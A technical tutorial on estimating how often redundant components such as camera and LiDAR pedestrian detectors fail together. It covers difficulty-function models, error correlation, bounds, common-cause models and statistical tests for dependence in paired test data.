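The difference is much larger when failures are rare and concentrated. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's numerical examples, about 99% of inputs cause no program to fail, while the hardest inputs cause 10% of programs to fail. The average program fails on 2 inputs in 10,000. A majority vote among five programs lowers this rate by a factor of about 100, but if failures were independent, it would lower it by a factor of more than 100,000. Getting below one failure in a billion takes seventeen programs, whereas five would be enough under independence. Eckhardt and Lee made up the distribution because there were no data on how θ varies in practice.

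They also found that adding voters can increase the failure rate. Under independence, adding voters to a majority vote always helps if each component fails less than half the time. When difficulty varies, a low average failure rate doesn't guarantee this, because voting raises the probability of failure on any demand where θ exceeds 0.5. If each detector in the occlusion example missed 60% of heavily occluded pedestrians instead of 40%, three voters would be best. One detector would miss 1.40% of all pedestrians, a majority vote of three would miss 1.30%, a vote of five 1.37% and a vote of seven 1.42%.

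### Why independent development is not enough

It is natural to expect that two teams who never communicate will produce programs that fail independently. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, explain what this expectation gets wrong. If the teams really work separately, then on any particular demand, learning that one program fails reveals nothing about the other. This is conditional independence, and they regard it as an ideal that real projects may not reach. But nobody knows in advance which demand will come next, and one program's failure is evidence that the demand is a hard one. Dividing the joint rate by the marginal rate gives the size of the effect:

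P(B|A) = E[θ] + Var(θ) / E[θ].

For the two detectors, this is about 1% + 31%. Separate companies, code and training data would not change it unless they also changed which pedestrians are hard to detect.

Experiments agree with the theory. As Littlewood and colleagues recount, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programs written separately to one specification in the 1980s and ran each on a million test cases. The programs failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI coding agents, using the same specification for a missile-launch decision program. They obtained 48 working programs from various combinations of agent, model and programming language. At least two programs failed together on 429 of the million cases, compared with about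 115 predicted under independence. Many of the shared failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification, where θ would be high.

That ratio of less than four understates the dependence. The average program failed on 387 cases, and the average majority vote of three failed on 131. Independent programs with the same individual error rates would have averaged fewer than one failure per vote of three. A vote can fail only on the 429 cases where at least two programs failed, so an average of about 30% of possible trios failed on each of those cases. Far more than two programs must have failed on many of them. Voting still removed about two thirds of the failures, so redundancy was useful even though the product rule greatly underestimated the joint error rate.

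### Components with different weaknesses

Eckhardt and Lee's model gives both components the same difficulty function, which is pessimistic for a camera and a LiDAR. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended it to programs developed by different methods. If θ_A and θ_B are the two difficulty functions, and the components again fail independently on any given demand, then

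P(A and B) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The covariance, Cov, is positive if demands that are hard for one component tend to be hard for the other, and negative if they tend to be easy for the other. When it is negative, the two components fail together less often than they would if they were independent.

In a second invented example, the camera misses 40% of the 2% of pedestrians affected by low sun. The LiDAR misses 40% of a different 2%, whose clothing reflects little laser light. Each detector misses 0.2% of the pedestrians outside its own 2% group. Each detector's marginal miss rate is still 0.996%, but the joint rate is only 0.0036%, about a third of what the product rule gives.

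This result requires that the detectors have different weaknesses and that the two groups overlap less than they would by chance. If people standing in low sun were as likely as anyone else to wear such clothing, the covariance would be zero and the product rule exact. Shared weaknesses can also easily cancel the benefit. If one pedestrian in 1,000 stood behind a van and each detector also missed 40% of these people, the joint rate would rise to 0.020%, almost twice the product rule's figure.

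Negative covariance has appeared in at least one experiment. Littlewood and colleagues report that Littlewood and Miller found a positive correlation between the difficulty functions of two groups of programs in Knight and Leveson's data, but a negative one in an experiment where researchers had planted errors in programs. Littlewood and colleagues call the negative case contrived and note that detecting it took 13 programs from one method and 29 from the other. A developer with one camera detector and one LiDAR detector has too few programs to do this. Littlewood and colleagues also warn that using different types of sensor does not justify assuming that the software behind them fails independently.

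When a system needs only one of its two components to work, the expected joint error rate of a mixed pair is never higher than the average of the rates for an all-A pair and an all-B pair, because (θ_A − θ_B)² cannot be negative. But a mixed pair can still be worse than two components built by the better method if the other method is much less reliable. For two-out-of-three voting, Littlewood and Miller found no similarly simple rule, and in some cases mixing methods makes the vote worse.

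### What a split by condition leaves out

The occlusion calculation assumes that the detectors fail independently among heavily occluded pedestrians. This is doubtful, because some of these pedestrians are much harder to see than others. Suppose that half are partly visible and half are almost completely hidden, and that each detector misses 10% of the first group and 70% of the second. Each detector still misses 40% overall, so its individual test results are unchanged. But the two detectors now miss the same 25% of heavily occluded pedestrians, up from 16%, and the overall joint error rate rises from 0.32% to 0.50%.

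Littlewood and colleagues write the joint rate of two particular components as the sum of three terms: the product of their marginal rates, the covariance of their miss rates across groups, and the average covariance of their failures within groups. A split by condition includes the first two terms and sets the third to zero. They expect the third to be positive in most cases, since demands in the same group tend to cause similar problems. A split therefore usually gives a lower limit on the joint rate, which can show that a claim is too optimistic but is not enough to show that it is safe.

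Gottschalk and colleagues tested whether grouping by difficulty would remove the dependence between two image classifiers. They sorted the test images into eight equal groups by how uncertain the two networks were about them. Even for networks with different training data and architectures, the error correlation within a group never fell below 0.23, and statistical tests rejected independence. Uncertainty is only a rough measure of difficulty, so better groups might have removed more of the dependence, but the result is a good reason to check for dependence within groups too.

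### The error correlation

The error correlation ρ summarises dependence without naming its causes. Let X₁ equal 1 when the first component fails and 0 otherwise, and define X₂ in the same way for the second. Their averages are the marginal error rates p₁ and p₂, and their variances are p₁(1 − p₁) and p₂(1 − p₂). The product X₁X₂ equals 1 only when both fail, so its average is the joint error rate. The Pearson correlation is the covariance divided by the square root of the product of the variances:

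ρ = (P(A and B) − p₁p₂) / √(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

Rearranging this gives

P(A and B) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

This is an identity, so it holds for any two components, whatever causes their failures. If both have the same small error rate p, the joint error rate is approximately p² + ρp. For the two detectors, ρ is 0.31 and the approximation gives 0.32%, as expected.

The term ρp shrinks only in proportion to p, so it soon makes up most of the joint error rate as components improve. The table shows the failure rate of a single component divided by that of a redundant pair.

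| ρ | p = 1% | p = 0.1% | p = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 0.001 | 91 | 500 | 909 |
| 0.01 | 50 | 91 | 99 |
| 0.1 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |

Once ρ is much larger than p, the gain from redundancy is about 1/ρ, however good the components are. Gottschalk and colleagues point out that even a correlation of 0.01, which they call extremely weak, limits the gain to a factor of about 100. Such a correlation also greatly increases the amount of testing needed to support a safety claim.

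When two components have equal and small error rates, ρ is approximately the probability that one errs given that the other has, as Berk, Kroll and colleagues (2017) show for sensors in *Bayesian Test Design for Reliability Assessments of Safety-Relevant Environment Sensors*. In the occlusion example, ρ is 0.31 and this probability is 0.32.

The correlation depends on the operating conditions as well as on the detectors. In a suburb where only 0.5% of pedestrians are heavily occluded, the same two detectors have an error correlation of 0.20. Combining that correlation with the city's marginal rates would give a joint rate of 0.21%, about a third too low. Splitting the data by condition avoids this error, because the engineer can keep the miss rates within each group and change only the share of occluded pedestrians.

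### Bounds that need no assumption

The marginal error rates limit the joint rate even when nothing is known about dependence. Both components cannot fail more often than either one does. And the probability that at least one fails, p₁ + p₂ − P(A and B), cannot exceed 1. Together these give

max(0, p₁ + p₂ − 1) ≤ P(A and B) ≤ min(p₁, p₂).

For rare failures, the lower bound is zero. The upper bound is the error rate of the better component, so a redundant pair is at least as reliable as that component. For the two detectors, the joint rate must be between 0 and 0.996%. This range is wide, but a claim based on its upper end holds however dependent the failures are.

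The bounds also restrict ρ. Suppose that one detector misses 0.1% of pedestrians and the other 5%. If the better detector fails only when the other does too, adding the weaker detector does not reduce misses, but ρ is only 0.14. Components with very different error rates can therefore have a low correlation despite complete dependence. Two components that each fail 1% of the time cannot have a correlation below about −0.01, the value at which they never fail together.

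Partial knowledge of the difficulty function can tighten the upper bound. *Estimating worst case failure dependency with partial knowledge of the difficulty function* (Bishop and Strigini, 2014) considers pairs that share a difficulty function and fail independently on any given demand. If θ never exceeds θ_max, the expected joint rate is at most θ_max × p. In the occlusion example, knowing only that the chance of missing any given pedestrian is at most 40% would give a bound of 0.398%, close to the true 0.32%. If the hardest pedestrian might be impossible to detect, θ_max is 1 and the bound returns to p.

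The ratio k of the highest difficulty to the lowest is also enough to give an upper bound on the joint rate. The joint rate is at most (k + 1)²/(4k) times the product rule's figure, however often the hard demands occur. Bishop and Strigini had data on about 3,000 programs that solved a simple mathematical problem. Difficulty ranged from 0.101 to 0.228, so k was 2.25 and the joint rate could exceed the product by at most 17%. For the two detectors, k is 200, which allows a joint rate about 50 times the product. The bound is close to the product only if the easiest demands are fairly difficult compared with the hardest.

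In practice, θ_max is hard to estimate. For simple software, Bishop and Strigini suggest using the probability that a program contains any fault at all, since a program without faults cannot fail. This doesn't help with learned detectors, because all of them miss some pedestrians. The bound also assumes conditional independence, so unlike the general bounds, it may not hold if the developers share mistakes.

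### Three or more components

With three components, checking every pair for independence is not enough. For example, if each component fails on 100 of 10,000 demands and each pair shares exactly one failure, every pair has a joint failure rate of 1 in 10,000. This equals 0.01 × 0.01, so every pair is independent and every ρ is zero. If the three components were mutually independent, they would all fail together on one demand in a million. But all three pairs may share their one failure on the same demand, in which case all three components fail together on 1 demand in 10,000, which is 100 times more often.

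A system that needs only one of the three to work therefore fails much more often than the pairwise rates suggest. A two-out-of-three vote fails less often than it would under full independence, with one failure instead of almost three. Pairwise rates alone therefore don't determine the system's failure rate. With pairwise rates of 0.32%, as in the occlusion example, a two-out-of-three vote can fail on anywhere from 0.32% to 0.96% of demands, depending on how often all three components fail together.

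Eckhardt and Lee objected to an earlier model because they doubted that one correlation coefficient could describe how several programs fail together when the probability of a shared failure varies from input to input.

### Models for common failures

Engineers often fill in the missing information with a model that has one parameter for dependence. Three such models are common, each based on different assumptions about how failures coincide.

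The beta-factor model, which comes from hardware reliability, divides each component's failure probability p into a share β, caused by events that disable all the components at once, and an independent remainder. For a pair, the joint rate is approximately βp + (1 − β)²p². The model suits a blown fuse that cuts power to every sensor better than it suits a parked van, which makes each detector likely to fail but doesn't make all of them fail together.

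The beta-binomial model treats θ as a random quantity that varies from demand to demand according to a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. It is Eckhardt and Lee's model with a particular shape for the difficulty. Berk and colleagues use it for a majority vote of three sensors and set the two parameters of the curve from p and ρ:

a = p(1 − ρ)/ρ and b = (1 − p)(1 − ρ)/ρ.

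The beta-binomial model assumes that all components have the same error rate and that every pair has the same correlation. It cannot represent negative dependence. For correlations below 0.01, Berk and colleagues switch to another model because the beta-binomial calculation becomes numerically unreliable.

A copula is a function that turns marginal probabilities into joint ones. The simplest copula is multiplication, which gives the product rule. A common alternative, the Gaussian copula, gives each component a hidden score drawn from a normal distribution and counts a failure when the score falls below a threshold. Each component has its own threshold, which sets its error rate, so error rates can differ. The correlation r between the hidden scores sets the dependence. This r differs from the error correlation ρ, and confusing the two causes large miscalculations. In the occlusion example,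 r must be about 0.75 to produce a ρ of 0.31.

The next table shows each model's predictions for three detectors after fitting it to the marginal and pairwise miss rates of the occlusion example.

| | Two given detectors miss | At least two of three miss | All three miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion example | 0.320% | 0.705% | 0.128% |
| Independence | 0.010% | 0.030% | 0.0001% |
| Beta-factor, β = 0.32 | 0.320% | 0.330% | 0.316% |
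| Beta-binomial, ρ = 0.31 | 0.320% | 0.651% | 0.155% |
| Gaussian copula, r = 0.75 | 0.320% | 0.615% | 0.173% |

All three models match the pair because an engineer fitted each model's parameter to it. The beta-factor model assumes that a common cause disables either all three detectors or none, so it underestimates the failure rate of the vote by more than half and overestimates how often all three fail. The other two models come closer here, but a different pattern of difficulty could favour a different model, and the pairwise data are not enough to determine which is right.

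Rare failures are a further problem because testers see few of them and may estimate their dependence from more common ones. A Gaussian copula with r fixed at 0.5 implies that dependence fades as failures become rarer. The probability that a second component fails given that the first has is 32% when each fails 10% of the time, 13% when each fails 1% of the time, and 2.3% at 0.01%. In the occlusion example, P(B|A) instead rose from 32% to 40% when the detectors improved on visible pedestrians. Other copulas, such as the t copula, keep rare failures linked, but a single measured joint rate is not enough to determine which family to use.

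Fixing ρ or β is also risky. In both the beta-binomial and the beta-factor model, the joint rate for rare failures is roughly the parameter times p, so a percentage error in the parameter causes about the same percentage error in the joint rate. If an engineer took a β of 10% from experience with hardware, the calculated joint rate for the two detectors would be 0.11%, a third of the true value.

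### Choosing a method

The general upper bound is the right choice when it is low enough for the purpose, or when nobody has measured how the components fail together. If the car in the example may miss up to 1% of pedestrians, either detector's marginal rate of 0.996% meets the target, so no argument about dependence is needed. The bound is also useful for a system that needs both components to work, because dependence affects its failure rate much less.

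Splitting by common cause is better when engineers know the main causes and can measure error rates under each. It is the only one of these methods that shows where the joint failures come from, and engineers can adapt it to new operating conditions. Its weakness is that it assumes failures are independent within each group. Engineers can rely less on this assumption by using the upper bound in the worst group and the product rule elsewhere. For the two detectors, this gives 0.02 × 0.4 + 0.98 × 0.002², or 0.80%. That is only slightly lower than the general bound, because the heavily occluded group causes most of the misses.

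A fitted model is most useful when testers have recorded enough joint failures to estimate its parameter and need to predict the error rate of a combination they have not measured, such as a vote among three components. It is a poor basis for claims about failures much rarer than those in the data. Engineers should fit at least two models that match the measurements equally well and see how far their predictions differ.

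When the methods give very different estimates, it is often best to measure the joint rate in the group that causes the disagreement. In the example, the overall joint rate is 0.32% if the detectors fail independently on heavily occluded pedestrians, and 0.80% if their failures there are completely dependent. If testers found that both detectors missed 25% of these pedestrians, the estimate would be 0.50%, and they would not need a model of how occlusion affects the two detectors.

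## Testing recorded data for dependence

Every calculation of a joint error rate relies on assumptions about how components fail. Engineers can check those assumptions against recorded failures, but only if every component received the same demands.

### Collecting paired results

Testers record a set of drives with both sensors, and annotators label every pedestrian for whom the car had to brake. The testers then run both detectors on the recordings, with the software and detection thresholds intended for the road. They note whether each detector found each pedestrian in time, using a table with one row per pedestrian and a 0 or 1 for each detector. Each row should also give the drive, the place and any suspected common causes, such as the degree of occlusion, for use in later steps.

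To fill in the list, testers have to match detections to labelled pedestrians. *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (Nagao and Machida, 2026) compared object detectors in a driving simulator and required the area shared by the detector's box and the labelled box to be at least half of the area they covered together. A rule like this can create shared failures, because a distant pedestrian's box is small and a slight error in position can make both detectors fail the rule even if the car would have braked correctly. It is safer to allow whatever position error the safety requirement allows, and then repeat the count with a looser rule to see whether the shared misses disappear.

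Wrong labels can be counted as shared misses. If 1 label in 1,000 marks a poster as a pedestrian and both detectors correctly ignore it, a test with 100,000 labels gains 100 false shared misses. A person should check the raw data for every shared miss, which is usually practical because there are few of them.

### The two-by-two table

For two detectors, the whole list reduces to four counts. These are the counts for the occlusion example:

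| | LiDAR misses | LiDAR detects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera misses | 320 | 676 | 996 |
| Camera detects | 676 | 98,328 | 99,004 |
| Total | 996 | 99,004 | 100,000 |

Independence would predict only about 10 shared misses.

Call the four counts a (both miss), b (only the camera misses), c (only the LiDAR misses) and d (neither misses). The error correlation is then

ρ = (ad − bc) / √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)),

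which gives 0.31, as before. Many papers call the same quantity φ. Another common measure is the odds ratio, ad/bc. When the camera misses a pedestrian, the odds of a LiDAR miss are 320 to 676; when the camera detects the pedestrian, they are 676 to 98,328. The first odds are about 69 times the second. Under independence the ratio would be 1. The standard error of its natural logarithm is approximately √(1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d), which gives a 95% confidence interval from 59 to 80.

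The two measures can disagree about which pair of components is more dependent. Suppose a second pair consists of a camera detector that misses 1,000 of 100,000 pedestrians and a poor LiDAR detector that misses 10,000, including 900 of the camera's 1,000. The odds ratio is 89, higher than for the first pair, but ρ is only 0.27. Because the two error rates are so different, ρ could not exceed 0.30 even if the LiDAR missed all 1,000. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, observed such a reversal in pairs of AI agents and reproduced it on two other systems for running the models. The reversal also affects the Jaccard index, the share of demands with at least one failure on which both components fail. The researchers prefer the odds ratio for comparing pairs because differences in error rates do not limit its range. But the odds ratio is little help in estimating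 how often a system will fail, so a test report should give all four counts so that readers can calculate the measures they need.

The table must also include the demands that both detectors handled correctly. If a developer kept only the recordings in which at least one detector failed, d would be zero and ρ would be −0.68. The detectors would appear to have opposite weaknesses only because every pedestrian one detector found in those recordings was missed by the other.

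Oversampling difficult cases distorts the table less obviously. It is a sensible way to collect more failures, but testers then have to weight each group by its real share of traffic before calculating an overall joint rate.

### Choosing a test

Even independent detectors would share some misses, so testers need to know whether chance could explain any shared misses beyond the number expected under independence. The literature uses several statistics, which measure different things.

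| Method | Question it answers | Result for the occlusion example |
|---|---|---|
| Chi-square test | Do the counts differ from those independence predicts? | 9,900, where 3.84 is significant at the 5% level |
| Fisher's exact test | The same, for small counts | p far below 0.001 |
| Hypergeometric Z score | How many standard deviations is the overlap from its expected value? | 99 |
| Cohen's kappa | How much do the patterns of success and failure agree, beyond chance? | 0.31 |
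| McNemar's test | Do the two components have different error rates? | 0, so no sign of a difference |

The chi-square test takes the difference between the observed and predicted count in each cell, squares it, divides it by the predicted count and adds up the four results. For a two-by-two table the total equals Nρ², where N is the number of demands and ρ measures the strength of the dependence. A large total may therefore reflect a weak dependence recorded over many demands.

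The usual chi-square threshold is an approximation that becomes unreliable when an expected count falls below about 5, which often happens when failures are rare. Suppose a camera and a LiDAR detector each miss 10 of 1,000 pedestrians and have one miss in common, when the expected number under independence is 0.1. Chi-square is 8.3, which gives a probability of 0.4% under the approximation. Fisher's exact test calculates the probability directly. If the LiDAR's 10 misses fell at random among the 1,000 pedestrians, at least one would coincide with a camera miss 9.6% of the time, so a single shared miss is weak evidence of dependence. Two shared misses would be strong evidence, because two or more would occur by chance only 0.4% of the time.

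Fisher's test relies on the hypergeometric distribution, which describes the overlap between two random selections of fixed size. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, use the same distribution to score pairs of programs written by language models. If the programs fail F₁ and F₂ of T tests and share O failures, then

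Z = (O − E) / √V, with E = F₁F₂/T and V = F₁F₂(T − F₁)(T − F₂) / (T²(T − 1)).

The score allows for how many tests each program fails, so two poor programs do not count as dependent just because both fail often. But Z also equals ρ√(T − 1), so scores from test suites of different sizes are not comparable. The average pair scored 2.04 on ordinary tests (ten per problem) and 3.39 on edge cases (about 21 per problem). If ρ were the same in both groups, the larger number of edge cases would account for most of that rise.

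When there are many components, testers can also count the demands on which at least two fail and compare this count with the number expected under independence. Ron and colleagues used this test, which they took from Knight and Leveson's experiment, and found an excess of about 29 standard deviations. The test counts a demand the same whether two programs fail on it or forty, so it helps to calculate φ for every pair too, as Ron and colleagues did.

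### Kappa and McNemar's test

Vision researchers often measure shared errors with Cohen's kappa, which they call error consistency when they apply it to whether answers are right or wrong. The definition comes from *Beyond accuracy* (2020), which compared neural networks with human observers. Kappa is

κ = (p_obs − p_exp) / (1 − p_exp),

where p_obs is the share of demands on which both components are right or both are wrong, and p_exp is the share that independence predicts. In the occlusion example these are 98.65% and 98.03%, and κ is 0.31. The raw agreement of almost 99% says very little, because two independent detectors with the same error rates would agree almost as often.

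Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, interpret kappa as the fraction of results one component would have to copy from the other. If the second component copied the first one's result on a fraction q of demands and otherwise succeeded or failed independently at the same rate, kappa would equal q. The LiDAR's results thus overlap with the camera's as if it had copied 31% of them.

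This interpretation requires equal error rates. κ and ρ are then the same, but for the pair with error rates of 1% and 10%, κ is 0.15 and ρ is 0.27. If only one component makes errors in the test, κ is 0, and if neither does, κ is undefined. Klein and colleagues found that confidence intervals for κ were about 0.2 wide even with 400 trials, and wider still for very accurate classifiers. They also found that small tests of accurate classifiers tended to underestimate κ, and they recommend calculating the intervals by resampling the data. *Beyond accuracy* points out that an old formula Cohen proposed for the interval is wrong.

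McNemar's test uses the same table but ignores the shared misses. It calculates (b − c)²/(b + c). In the occlusion example, b and c are both 676, so the result is zero regardless of how many misses the detectors share. A large value means that one detector fails more often than the other, which is useful when choosing between them but is not evidence about independence.

*Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) reports both statistics for two automatic classifiers that judged whether language models' written reasoning was faithful. In one group of 650 cases, κ was 0.11 and McNemar's statistic was 144.9. In a second group of 1,531 cases, κ was 0.36 and McNemar's statistic was 47.6. The classifiers agreed more closely in the second group, but in both groups one judged reasoning faithful significantly more often than the other.

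### Splitting the table by condition

A significant result shows that failures coincide more often than independence predicts, but it doesn't explain why. If occlusion explains all of the excess, the detectors should be independent among pedestrians with the same degree of occlusion. The occlusion example was constructed to meet this condition, so the detectors share exactly the 320 misses that independence predicts among the 2,000 heavily occluded pedestrians.

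With many groups, some will have too few failures to test usefully on their own. The Mantel–Haenszel test combines the groups' data. For each group, it uses the observed number of shared misses minus the number expected under independence, and the variance V from the formula for the Z score. The statistic is the square of the summed differences, divided by the sum of the variances. The 5% threshold is again 3.84.

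In the occlusion example, the statistic is 0.001, so occlusion accounts for all of the dependence. The odds ratio is 69 for the whole table, but the Mantel–Haenszel odds ratio, an average across groups, is 1.00.

In the earlier variant, where some occluded pedestrians are much harder to see than others, both detectors miss 500 of the occluded pedestrians instead of 320. The test statistic rises to about 280 and the combined odds ratio to 5.0. Occlusion still explains most of the shared misses, but reviewers should look for another difference among the occluded pedestrians.

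*A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) applies the same idea to language models that judge other models' answers. It scores each task 1 if both models failed and 0 otherwise, subtracts the product of their failure probabilities at that level of difficulty, and averages the differences. In the variant with 500 shared misses, this average is 180 per 100,000 pedestrians, or 0.18 percentage points. The split by occlusion underestimates the joint error rate by this amount, so the average is easier to act on than a test statistic.

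Three things can make a stratified test misleading:

- Opposite effects cancel. If detectors share too many misses at night and too few by day, the sum may be close to zero, so testers should also look at each large group separately.
- Broad groups mix easy and hard demands. Nogueira and colleagues separate ordinary tests from edge cases because tests differ in difficulty, but their score still assumes that all tests within each of those two groups are equally likely to cause a failure.
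- Groups based on the detectors' own errors create dependence or hide it. Among pedestrians whom exactly one detector missed, for example, a camera miss always means a LiDAR detection.

Even a good stratified result justifies the product rule only within each group.

### When the test finds no dependence

Suppose two detectors each miss 10 of 1,000 pedestrians and share none of these misses. No test will find significant positive dependence in this data, but that does not justify multiplying the two miss rates to claim a joint rate of 0.01%. If the detectors were independent, the expected number of shared misses would be only 0.1, and zero would still be a likely result if the true joint rate were several times higher than 0.01%. The 95% upper confidence bound on the joint rate is about 0.3%, which is 30 times the product.

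If 1,000 demands produce no shared failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on the joint failure rate p is the solution of (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05. For N demands without a shared failure, the bound is approximately 3/N. Gottschalk and colleagues derive the general version, −ln(α)/N for a confidence level of 1 − α. At 99.99% confidence, the numerator is about 9.2 instead of 3.

Detectors as dependent as those in the occlusion example can pass a test this small. With a joint miss rate of 0.32%, a sample of 1,000 pedestrians would contain at most one shared miss about 17% of the time. If each detector missed about 10 pedestrians, that would not be statistically significant evidence of dependence.

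Weak dependence is even harder to detect, but for two detectors with 1% miss rates, a ρ of 0.01 doubles the joint miss rate. With data on 10,000 pedestrians, this correlation adds only about 1 to the chi-square statistic, so a chi-square test would usually miss it. Proving that ρ is low enough to ignore takes about as much data as testing the whole system directly.

It is therefore better to report an upper bound on the joint rate than a finding of no dependence. If there are some shared failures, the Clopper–Pearson method, an exact binomial calculation, gives the bound. For 320 shared misses among 100,000 pedestrians, the test report can state a joint rate of 0.32% with a 95% upper bound of 0.35%, and make no claim about independence.

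The same approach works for more than two components, though the calculation is harder. Bhardwaj and colleagues measure how often several components succeed separately and together, put a Clopper–Pearson interval around each measurement, and use a computer search to find the lowest system reliability consistent with all the intervals. For a chain of four agents, measuring 14 quantities instead of 10 raised the guaranteed reliability from 0.25 to 0.41. They also prove that if a fitted dependence model is wrong, a confidence bound calculated from it can become less trustworthy as the data grow, because the interval narrows around the wrong value.

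### Pedestrians from the same drive

All these tests and bounds treat each pedestrian as separate evidence. But pedestrians recorded on one drive share the weather, the streets and any dirt on the sensors, so if both detectors miss one, they are more likely to miss another. A hundred pedestrians from a single rainy drive therefore provide less evidence than a hundred from different drives.

The design effect measures how much less. If each drive contains m pedestrians, and r is the correlation between the results for two pedestrians on the same drive, it is

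design effect = 1 + (m − 1)r.

The effective sample size is the number of pedestrians divided by this figure. For the joint rate, each pedestrian's result is whether both detectors missed them, so r describes how much shared misses cluster within drives. It differs from ρ, which relates two detectors' results for the same pedestrian.

Suppose the 100,000 pedestrians come from 1,000 drives with 100 pedestrians each, and r is 0.05. The design effect is 5.95, so they provide as much evidence as about 16,800 separate pedestrians, and the upper bound on the joint rate rises from 0.35% to about 0.40%. A rough correction for the chi-square test is to divide the statistic by the design effect. The occlusion example would remain highly significant, but a statistic of 8 would fall to 1.3 and no longer be significant.

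Clustering matters more in the small test without shared misses. If its 1,000 pedestrians come from 50 drives and r is 0.1, the effective sample size is 345, and the upper bound rises from 0.3% to almost 0.9%. Testers cannot estimate r from a test with no shared misses, so they have to take it from other data or choose a cautious value.

If there are enough shared misses, testers can use the block bootstrap, which doesn't require r. They draw drives at random from the recorded set, putting each one back after drawing it, until they have drawn as many as the set contains. They count all of a drive's pedestrians each time it is drawn, then recalculate the joint rate. They repeat this several thousand times and use the value that 95% of the recalculated rates fall below as the upper bound. The same repetitions give intervals for ρ, κ and the odds ratio.

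The block bootstrap fails when the data contain no shared misses, because every resampled set also has none and the upper bound is zero. It is also unreliable when there are only a few drives, or when most of the shared misses come from one or two of them. In all these cases, the Clopper–Pearson bound with a cautious design effect is a better choice.

The right block depends on what the demands share. For tests that count frames, Gottschalk and colleagues assume that images taken less than one metre apart are probably highly correlated and that little correlation remains after ten metres, but they call these distances ad hoc. A van parked all day can affect every pedestrian who steps out from behind it, and different cars may record it on different drives. Grouping the data by street as well as by drive would show whether such places matter.

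Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analyzed 5,300 results that 53 people obtained by running language models on 394 questions. Results from the same person or on the same question were related, so Ding calculated the main confidence intervals by resampling people and then questions within each person's results. Ding then repeated the analysis by resampling questions alone. *A Universal Cliff and a Design Fingerprint* (2026), a study of how language models detect defects, reported Fisher's exact test both on 24 runs for each generation of a model and on the 96 individual error records from those runs. If a finding is significant only when every record is treated as independent, clustering may be the reason.

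### Measuring overlap between object detectors

The two-by-two table for pedestrians covers misses but not false alarms, and the number of possible outcomes doubles with each additional detector. Nagao and Machida propose two summary measures that cover both kinds of error and any number of detectors. For each image, they list every labelled object and every false detection. They then calculate what share of this list all the detectors got wrong, and what share at least one of them got wrong:

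Cov_OD = 1 − the average share that all detectors got wrong

Cer_OD = 1 − the average share that at least one detector got wrong

"Cov" stands for coverage, "Cer" for certainty and "OD" for object detection. In the paper's example, an image contains a person whom both detectors find, a bicycle that only one finds and a dog that neither finds, so Cov_OD is two thirds and Cer_OD is one third. Older versions of the measures count a whole image as wrong if it contains any error, so both values would be zero.

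No voting rule can correct an error that all detectors make, and a sensible rule will not reject a detection that all of them get right. The reliability of the combined system therefore lies between Cer_OD and Cov_OD. If the occlusion example is scored per pedestrian and without false alarms, Cer_OD is 98.33%, the success rate when both detectors must detect the pedestrian, and Cov_OD is 99.68%, the success rate when either is enough.

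Neither measure shows whether errors overlap more than chance would predict, but for two detectors the measures can be used to calculate an upper limit on the overlap expected by chance. The share that both got wrong plus the share that at least one got wrong equals the sum of the two individual error shares. The average of the individual shares is therefore (2 − Cov_OD − Cer_OD)/2, and their product, which is the overlap expected by chance, cannot exceed the square of that average. The table applies this calculation to three of the 21 pairs that Nagao and Machida tested on images from a simulated town.

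| Pair of detectors | Cov_OD | Cer_OD | Shared errors | Highest possible product | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS and SSD | 0.929 | 0.678 | 7.1% | 3.9% | 1.8 |
| SSD and YOLOv5n | 0.842 | 0.702 | 15.8% | 5.2% | 3.0 |
| YOLOv8n and YOLOv11n | 0.855 | 0.768 | 14.5% | 3.6% | 4.1 |

FCOS and SSD, which have different architectures, had the highest Cov_OD of all the pairs, and SSD and YOLOv5n had the lowest. But the errors of the two YOLO detectors overlapped more, relative to the product of their error rates. A low Cov_OD can come from poor detectors as well as dependent ones, so Cov_OD should not be used alone to measure dependence.

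The measures also showed that adding a different model can be more useful than adding viewpoints. One detector had a Cov_OD of 0.806. Feeding it images from four more cameras, all within 60 centimetres of the first, raised this to 0.903, while adding one detector of a different design to the original camera raised it to 0.904.

Both measures have drawbacks for a safety claim because they combine misses with false alarms, which have different consequences, and give every image the same weight. For example, if both detectors miss the only pedestrian in one image and find all nine in another, Cov_OD is 0.5, although they missed only one pedestrian in ten. Separate tables for misses and false alarms, with one entry per encounter, avoid both problems.

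### Estimating error rates without labels

Labelling is expensive, and cars on the road record far more data than annotators can check. Without labels, testers can still see where the camera and the LiDAR disagree, but they can't see which pedestrians both sensors miss.

Capture–recapture, a method biologists use to estimate the size of animal populations, is one way to estimate how many pedestrians both detectors miss. Biologists catch and mark some animals, release them, and later catch a second sample. The share of marked animals in the second sample is an estimate of the share of the population they marked. With detectors, the camera provides one sample of pedestrians and the LiDAR the other. If they detect pedestrians independently, the estimated number that both miss is bc/d.

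In the occlusion example, this gives 676 × 676 / 98,328, or about 5 pedestrians, but the true number is 320. The estimate is too low by a factor of 69, which equals the odds ratio. The method assumes an odds ratio of 1, and checking that assumption requires the missing count. It also underestimates each detector's miss rate, at 0.68% instead of 0.996%.

Labels that come from the detectors themselves are no better. If annotators only check objects that at least one detector reported, the 320 shared misses disappear from the test set. The table then has no shared misses. Independent detectors would average almost 5 and would have none only about 1% of the time, so a tester could wrongly conclude that these detectors are significantly better than independent.

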